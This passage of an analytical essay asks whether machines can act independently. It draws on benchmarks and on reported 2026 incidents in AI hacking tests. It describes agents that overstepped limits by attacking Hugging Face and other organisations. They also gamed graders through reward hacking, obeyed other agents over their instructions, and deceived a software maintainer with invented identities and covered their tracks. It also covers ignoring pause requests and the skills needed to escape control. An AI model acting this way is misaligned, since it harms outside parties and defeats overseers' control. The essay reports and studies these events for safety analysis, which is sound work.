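
If Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 operations a second is right, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. On these estimates, developers have already used more than a human lifetime's worth of computation to train a single model. GPT-4 was far from matching a person at everything, so either Carlsmith's estimate is too low or the training used computation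 inefficiently. The second explanation is at least partly true, because these networks need large amounts of data.

### Brain-like features that nobody built in

Some trained networks have come to resemble brains in ways that their makers did not plan. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared networks that recognise objects in pictures with recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys. They showed both the same images and tried to predict each recording site's response from a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units:

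predicted response = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Each *a* is the activity of one unit, and the researchers fitted the weights, *w*, on some images and tested them on others. The best network's top layer predicted about half of the variation, excluding noise, in the highest visual area they recorded. The researchers had selected and trained the network to recognise objects, not to resemble a monkey's brain. Networks that recognised objects better generally predicted the neurons better too.

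But a weighted sum of many units can predict a neuron's response even if the network and the brain arrive at it in different ways. Carlsmith mentions that such networks make mistakes no person would make, for example when someone alters an image slightly to fool them.

Similar results for language need even more caution. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models against brain recordings of people reading and listening. In some of the data, the best model predicted nearly all the variation that was not noise. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined three widely used sets of recordings and found a flaw in the usual method. Brain activity changes slowly, so recordings made close together are alike whatever the person is reading. When researchers assigned moments to the fitting set and the test set at random, a trivial predictor that used only how close together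 two moments were outperformed the language models.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined and altered the inner workings of language models made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for something like the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe brains have. On this theory, specialised systems do most of the brain's work separately and unconsciously. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where many systems can use it, and people can then talk about it and reason with it.

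At each layer, a language model stores its intermediate results for each token as a long list of numbers, *h*. Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in this list at layer *l* would change the final list, from which the model picks its words, at the same position or any later one:

*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final layer, later position) ÷ ∂*h*(layer *l*, current position)

The researchers averaged over 1,000 prompts to remove the effects of any particular context. Applying the result to the model's activity at a given moment gives a ranked list of the words that such activity tends to make the model produce sooner or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens and the activity it picks out the J-space.

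In one experiment, the model had to copy a sentence about a crooked painting while silently working out 3² − 2. In the middle layers, the list showed "nine" and then "seven", although neither word appeared in the output. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the J-space activity for "Spanish" with that for "French". The model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in and "Bonjour" when asked for the local word for hello, but it continued the passage in Spanish when that was its only task.

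The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the model's activity, yet it had most of the influence on what the model reported. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and tried to replace its choice by altering its activity. The substitute reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials when they used only the part of a concept's representation inside the J-space, but in 5% when they used the much larger remainder. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but did badly at more complex reasoning.

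Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark. They helped to develop the workspace theory, and they stress that neither the design of the network nor its training explicitly called for such a structure. They also describe several differences from the brain:

- In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all. The model often settles abruptly on one reading of ambiguous evidence, but nobody has yet run the decisive test, which would show it images of gradually increasing strength.
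- The J-space can hold about 25 concepts, while human working memory holds three or four items. Many of the 25 overlap, however, and later analysis suggested about six distinct ideas.
- The brain keeps its workspace active through loops between regions. Within one pass through a language model, information travels only forwards.
- The brain is thought to have specialised neurons for the workspace, and the model has none.

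Dehaene and Naccache are well placed to judge, but they are not neutral about evidence for their own theory. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also shows that the company invited their comments, and that some of the later analyses answered their questions. The lens is limited too, because it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to the researchers. It selects activity by its effect on words, so this activity would be expected to affect the model's reports. The more informative result is that the same activity also carries the steps of silent reasoning.

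The model learned from text that people wrote, so it may have picked up this structure by imitating the products of human thought. If so, the study is weak evidence that any capable machine would develop a workspace. The study still counts against premise (2), because even if a sceptic is right that some of the brain's organisation is necessary for reasoning, training can apparently produce something similar without anyone copying it or knowing in advance where in the network it will be.

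### Longer tasks, harder mathematics and unfamiliar games

The research organisation METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Its staff time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's "time horizon", the value of *t* at which the model succeeds half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave a horizon of 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours.

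In May 2026 METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. A model that completes most of even the longest tasks leaves too few failures to show at what task length its success rate drops. METR published more figures in June but described them as not robust, so nobody knows how much further the horizon has risen. The rise from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings in three years. A correction in March 2026 lowered the recent values by up to 20%, which is small compared with that rise.

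A model with a horizon of 16 hours fails half of the tasks of that length, and its horizon for 80% success is much shorter. The tasks also have clear goals and results that are easy to score, unlike much of the work people do. A 16-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can replace a person for two working days.

Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, consists of research-level problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best system solved about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes the best systems. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and replaced the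 original Tier 4 with a corrected set of 43. But the corrections cannot plausibly explain so large a rise.

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its benchmark ARC-AGI-3 to test how well a system copes with unfamiliar situations. Each task is a small game with no instructions, and the player must experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra received two scores on 3 September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

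The difference between Astra's scores came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize got the 62.7% with a standard harness that is the same for every company's models, and it treats this as the figure to compare with other models. It got the 99.9% with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long game. The higher score is still relevant to what machines can do, since a machine includes its supporting software as well as its network. Testing a model with only one harness may therefore badly underestimate what it could do with another.

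### Whether the scores are genuine

Landgrebe and Smith argue that benchmark scores prove much less than developers claim. Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the web, which often includes the questions and answers of published tests, so a model can score well by remembering them. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study in which some commercial models could fill in wrong answers that researchers had deleted from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the models had already seen the questions. They also mention companies that privately tested many versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result.

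Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems on which leading systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on it. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

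Remembered solutions raise a model's score above its real ability, while faulty tests push it below. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, have faulty tests. If those tests rejected every good solution, a perfect programmer who relied on no remembered solutions would score about 84%, not much more than the leading systems. The audit therefore shows that the benchmark is a poor measure, but it does not show how well the models can program. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, writing that the failure of a test does not show that the ability is absent.

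Landgrebe and Smith also compare SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that includes programs the public cannot see. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro at its release, while comparable models scored more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. They acknowledge that the newer tasks are longer and harder, which explains some of the difference.

They want tests built from new material that developers cannot train on, and predict that machines will fail these tests because machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training. The literal claim is already false, since most long messages people type to a language model are new sequences, and models usually handle them. A more reasonable version is that models will fail at unfamiliar kinds of problems.

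ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the test Landgrebe and Smith ask for. ARC Prize does not publish the games behind these scores, although it has to show them to a company's model to test it. The first results, in March 2026, fitted the prediction well, as models that did very well on older benchmarks could do almost nothing with the new games. Six months later the best standard score was 62.7%. Developers may have practised on the public sample games or built similar ones, and the hidden games may not be very different from those. If so, the models still learned a general skill from some games and applied it to others, which is more than remembering answers. Landgrebe and Smith could still reply that a game with fixed rules is nothing like the open, changing world their argument is about.

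FrontierMath is less well protected. Epoch keeps the problems off the web, but it has disclosed that OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has access to many of the problems and solutions. OpenAI's own score is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if Epoch had withheld them all from OpenAI.

Unsolved problems have no known answers that could leak into a model's training data. Epoch has assembled 68 of the hundreds of open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A low score on them would be little evidence of a model's limits, because human mathematicians have failed to solve them too, but even a few correct proofs would be hard to attribute to contamination. The main risk is that a problem thought to be open has already been solved. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied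 that the model had only found published solutions that he did not know about.

Better cases followed in 2026. In January the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI tools had solved Erdős problem 728 more or less on their own. He knew of no earlier solution, though people had found similar results with similar proofs. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI chose what to publish, and says the results without such proofs may contain errors. A checked proof shows a result is correct, but mathematicians still have to judge whether it is new and interesting. If even a small share of the 722 are both, contamination cannot explain what these systems do in mathematics.

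### Research that its judges rejected

Mathematics suits these systems because a computer can check a proof, so a model can attempt a problem many times and learn which attempts worked. Most research can't be checked this way. Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on such research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, usually with software tools. The researchers gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

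The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have remembered the answers. This work is closer than any game to the open-ended work that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind. But there were only two cases, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge other answers harshly. OpenAI's figures suggest a similar weakness. In September 2026 the company said it had built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, people still had to step in during more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours.

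Many experts think machines are decades away from matching the full range of human abilities. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of forecasters with good records. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median forecaster in 2047. Together, the experts' figures imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. As of July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system much sooner, in October 2032, though by a different definition.

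Some of the doubts concern the method. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He may be right, but he wants to replace them with another kind of trained network, not with a copy of the brain. A long wait for AGI would support premise (2) only if the missing abilities required the brain's wiring, and so far nobody has identified an ability that does. The institute's definition of AGI also requires a machine to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A machine could fall far short of that and still make plans and work around obstacles.

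## Whether existing systems have acted independently

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had attacked people or organisations unconnected to the tests. None of these agents had a copy of a brain's wiring, so the incidents directly test the counterargument.

All three cases happened in tests of hacking ability, so the testers had told the agents to break into something. Developers run these tests to find out how much harm a model could do, and they switch off the filters that normally stop it from hacking because the filters would hide its real ability. The dispute is about whether the agents went beyond what anyone had allowed, and why.

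### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, on a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string of characters. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), each agent was instructed to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

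Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents could read its messages, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared discoveries, divided the work and gave each other assignments. One agent, which had the same task as the first and far more computing time left, took over the first agent's notes and wrote about a tenth of all the assignments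 during its active periods.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce their flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flag. They wanted to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it, and began looking for a way into Hugging Face, which they thought might hold records of earlier tests. They got in on 11 July. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly joined the attack. About 700 agents took part in all. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and gained administrator access to part of the network.

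This effort was unnecessary because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting what they already had.

Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. Meanwhile, other agents had gained administrator access to a group of computers on OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's staff found these agents after an alarm on 19 July and connected them with the attack on Hugging Face the next day.

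Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote before acting. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. METR warned that its analysis might contain errors and that it could not rule out deliberate deception. The counts of motives and opinions are therefore less certain than the basic facts of the attack, which Hugging Face had also investigated.

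### Deception in a British test

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models. In late July, its staff ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated computer networks it uses to test hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the staff deliberately gave the models access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters. They did not specifically tell the models to leave real people alone. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the model to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its intended scope.

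AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, spread across ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3%).

These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere. A single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. The runs also influenced each other, because an agent left accounts and instructions in public, and agents in later runs found and used them.

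In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source program. It researched the program's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. They have found no resulting harm, but AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

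### Anthropic's mistaken simulations

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a model entered the real systems of an outside organisation. Three organisations were affected. Anthropic had managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed.

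In every case, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the tests with it. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. The three models involved behaved differently:

- **Opus 4.7** had to attack an invented company that happened to share its name with a real company's web address. In four runs it broke into the real company's systems, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but did not stop.
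- **Mythos 5** published malicious software in a public library, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It had noted early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026.
- **An internal test model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped without any prompting.

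### The case for an ordinary explanation

The agents had hard or impossible tasks and kept trying things that might help. They need not have had strange or hidden purposes to act as they did. OpenAI calls the attack on Hugging Face an unintended by-product of its models' attempts to solve the test. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was cautiously mapping out what it could do.

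METR's later findings mostly support this. The investigators had an AI model read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and label their reasons, allowing several for each agent. It labeled 97 as interested in how the test was scored and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. Scoring was the main motive for about 60% of the 100 agents. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, but it reached the same overall view from its other evidence.

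OpenAI thinks that training may help explain why the agents cheated. Complex forms of reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way the developers did not intend, became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training reinforced them. The company separately explains the agents' persistence by noting that they rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible, used a very large amount of reasoning, and kept thinking about how to satisfy the grader. An agent like this could attack Hugging Face without any grudge against it, if it had a task it could not solve honestly and some reason to think the attack might help.

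Mistakes by the testers also contributed to these incidents. Anthropic's models had false information about where they were, and Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure to give the models the right aims. AISI's mistaken prompts encouraged its agents to look beyond the test. AISI says this does not fully explain their behaviour, since some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

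Out-Law, a legal news service, reported that some commentators asked whether the incidents were a publicity stunt. That seems unlikely for the Hugging Face attack, because the victim announced it before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents, and outside investigators later read the transcripts. A publicity motive also seems unlikely for AISI, which has no product to advertise.

One of the METR investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot". A reader replied that the system may only have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating and hiding information can help with that. The two views are compatible. If an ordinary task is enough to make a system attack another company, people have more reason to worry, because ordinary tasks are common.

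### Unforeseen and unauthorised action

All three organisations saw behaviour they had not predicted. AISI did not expect its agents to deceive real people, and Anthropic did not know that its models could reach real people. OpenAI had more reason to expect what happened. According to its technical report, an agent left a note for other agents on 12 May, and a team at the company saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission later that month. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and decided that the run could continue. The leaders who dealt with a related breakdown in early July had not understood why the messages mattered. Somebody with all this information might well have predicted that agents would again exchange messages and use the internet without permission, though probably not that 700 of them would attack another company.

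Unforeseen action is a low standard, since even a pocket chess computer meets it. Unauthorised action is more important, and the ordinary explanation does little to weaken the Hugging Face case as an example of it. Samuel would have called the attack a subsidiary intention, derived from the goal of passing a test that people had set. But OpenAI had given its agents a limit as well as a goal, and they broke the limit in pursuing the goal. The explanation accounts for their motive but doesn't show that anyone permitted what they did.

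Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, so the attack was not simply a misunderstanding. One agent noted this and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In the transcripts it checked, METR found no agent that had concluded that the attack was an intended part of the test.

A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." So the situation did not force every agent to join the attack. But METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Its search of all the transcripts found at most six agents that had considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

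AISI's case is less clear-cut. Nobody had told its agents not to approach strangers online, so one could blame a gap in the instructions. But staff had provided internet access so that agents could download tools, and few people would take that as permission to invent identities and deceive a volunteer. The agent also tried to make its earlier activity look harmless, which suggests that it was not merely unaware of a rule. However, it might have thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, and AISI cannot yet tell how far it believed that.

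Anthropic's case is the weakest evidence of independent action among the three. For most of the time, its models appear to have believed that they were following instructions to attack simulated computers. The exception is Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic says the model continued because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but describes that reasoning in only two of the four runs. If the other two runs contain no similar reasoning, the explanation covers only half of them all.

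The attack on Hugging Face also bears on the narrower version of premise (1), that only something like a brain can make plans, work around obstacles and persist when people try to interfere. The agents planned and divided up work over several days, and when one route failed, they tried others. They overwrote each other's work, ignored requests to pause and made confident predictions that turned out wrong, but a group of people can also plan without being perfectly organised.

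The evidence that the agents could persist against interference is weaker. OpenAI's staff took an earlier message board offline on 5 July, and by 8 July new agents had built another, but they may not have known that anyone had removed the first. The research model was trained while the first board existed, so it may have learned to look for one. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, some waited for it to return or told the others that it was gone.

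All these models had fewer restraints than the ones customers use. OpenAI later found that agents in ExploitGym were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when it ran them with ChatGPT's instructions and supporting software. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on conditions that people control. However, those restraints do not bring the rate to zero, and developers will continue to test models without them.

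### Self-sustaining operation

None of the agents kept itself running. People started every run on computers they controlled, and OpenAI and AISI could end the runs by stopping those computers. METR identified eleven agents as the most important coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face. All of them had stopped by early on 12 July, and without them the attack soon faded.

The agents found a way for their work to outlast a single run. When an agent at OpenAI had nearly used up its allotted computing, it could pass its notes to another agent that would continue the work. AISI's agents did something similar with the accounts and instructions they left online. A project can continue this way even though every agent working on it stops, much as a company outlasts its employees. But it continues only as long as someone supplies new agents, which the testers were doing unintentionally.

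To run without its makers, a model would need a copy of its own connection strengths, computers to run on, money or some other way to get resources, and a way to stay running when people try to remove it. AISI tests models on each of these. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, it reported that success rates had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025. It cautioned that the tests used simplified settings and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

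A rate of 60% on the separate parts would not give a model a 60% chance of doing the whole thing. If it had to get through four stages in a row with a 60% chance at each, and could not try again, its chance of succeeding would be

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13

or 13%. Real stages would differ in difficulty, and a model might be able to retry some of them. On the other hand, a failed attempt outside a test might alert the people trying to stop it, which the calculation leaves out.

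AISI's findings also predate the models in the 2026 incidents, so they may understate what the newest models can do. In one of those incidents, Mythos 5 needed a phone number during its attack. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed, and then found a way that cost nothing. Anthropic says that none of its models copied itself out of the test or deliberately tried to escape. But the models were trying to retrieve a flag, so the incidents are weak evidence of how well they would do if they were trying to survive.

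### How much AI development still depends on people

A machine that ran for years would eventually fall behind its makers' newer systems unless it could improve itself. In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People supervised this work, and Anthropic said none of the research it measured was fully autonomous. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the exact share may be inaccurate.

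A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast, but a system that leads a piece of research can still depend on people for everything around it. People choose the company's priorities, pay for the computers and decide whether to use the results. Claude's code also still needs human review, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, as Claude produces more code, the time this review takes has come to limit how fast the company can work.

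The article mentions Amdahl's law, which relates the speed of a whole process to the part that nobody has made faster. If that part takes a share *r* of the original time, and everything else becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*s*)

If human review originally took a fifth of the time, the process would be only five times as fast even if Claude did all the other work instantly. People could remove this limit by letting Claude review its own code, but they would then lose a chance to notice what it had done.

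Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that systems able to build their own successors without people might increase the risk of losing control. Such a system would need its makers less, but it would not be self-sustaining if it ran on their computers and they could switch it off. A much simpler system could be self-sustaining without doing any research, as long as it could find and pay for computers. Anthropic's figures show how much the company's progress depends on people, so they are only indirect evidence of whether a model could survive without people.

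### Ends of their own

In its six runs, Anthropic saw no evidence of "a model pursuing a goal of its own". AISI likewise attributes its agents' actions to the task it gave them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to classify, because some stopped working on their own tasks.

OpenAI says these agents began to pursue whatever might be useful to the group, such as access, information and credentials. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." Agents also took goals from each other. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions did not cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

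Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR describes one that had a very large amount of computing left when other agents urged it to end its run as an experiment. It hesitated, then concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

The case that the agents were pursuing a goal of their own by helping the group is not strong, although neither OpenAI nor ExploitGym's creators had asked for any of this. The agent that gave up its run thought it had little to lose, because it believed the grader would disqualify it anyway. The group was also looking for a way to pass everyone's test, which is close to what each agent had been trying to do from the start. Finally, OpenAI trains some agents to work together on shared tasks, and it thinks the unauthorised cooperation began when agents carried this habit over to situations where they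 were supposed to work alone.

That last explanation leaves the question open, because training can produce an aim that no developer chose. If training led these models to value cooperation with other agents for its own sake, that would count as an end of their own. But a habit of answering requests from other agents would produce much the same messages, and the transcripts alone may not be enough to show whether the models had such an aim or only the habit.

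The table sets the cases against the four senses of independence.

| Case | Unforeseen action | Unauthorised action | Self-sustaining operation | Ends of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Yes, despite earlier warning signs | Yes, and many agents recognised it | No | Unclear: some agents put the group before their own tasks |
| AISI's test runs, July 2026 | Yes | Yes, in 10 of 122 runs, though the instructions had gaps | No | No evidence |
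| Anthropic's six runs | Yes | Doubtful, except when Opus 4.7 continued against a target it knew was real | No | No evidence |
| AISI's tests of survival skills, to 2025 | Not tested | Not tested | Some of the parts, in simplified settings | Not tested |
| Claude's share of Anthropic's research | Not measured | Not measured | No: people supervise it | Not measured |

An experiment could test whether the agents had a goal of their own or were only trying to pass the test. Researchers could recreate the message board in a closed simulation and convince the agents that the flags they already had would earn full marks. If the agents had attacked only to pass, they should submit their flags and stop. If they kept trying to gain access for the group, passing could not be their reason.

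One such result would not be enough, since the agents might be continuing out of habit or following another agent's orders. Researchers would have to find agents pursuing the same aim across unrelated tasks, with no other agent asking for it. The agents would also have to give up rewards for that aim, and find new ways to pursue it when the usual ones were blocked. Researchers would then have to confirm from the training records that no developer had deliberately rewarded it. If the agents also kept pursuing the aim after people told them to stop, it would be unauthorised as well as their own. Someone who thinks only organisms can have goals would still not accept this as proof, but would have to explain the behaviour in some other way.

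Outside investigators have not been able to do this with the model that led the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it before METR arrived, and METR's agreement with the company did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.
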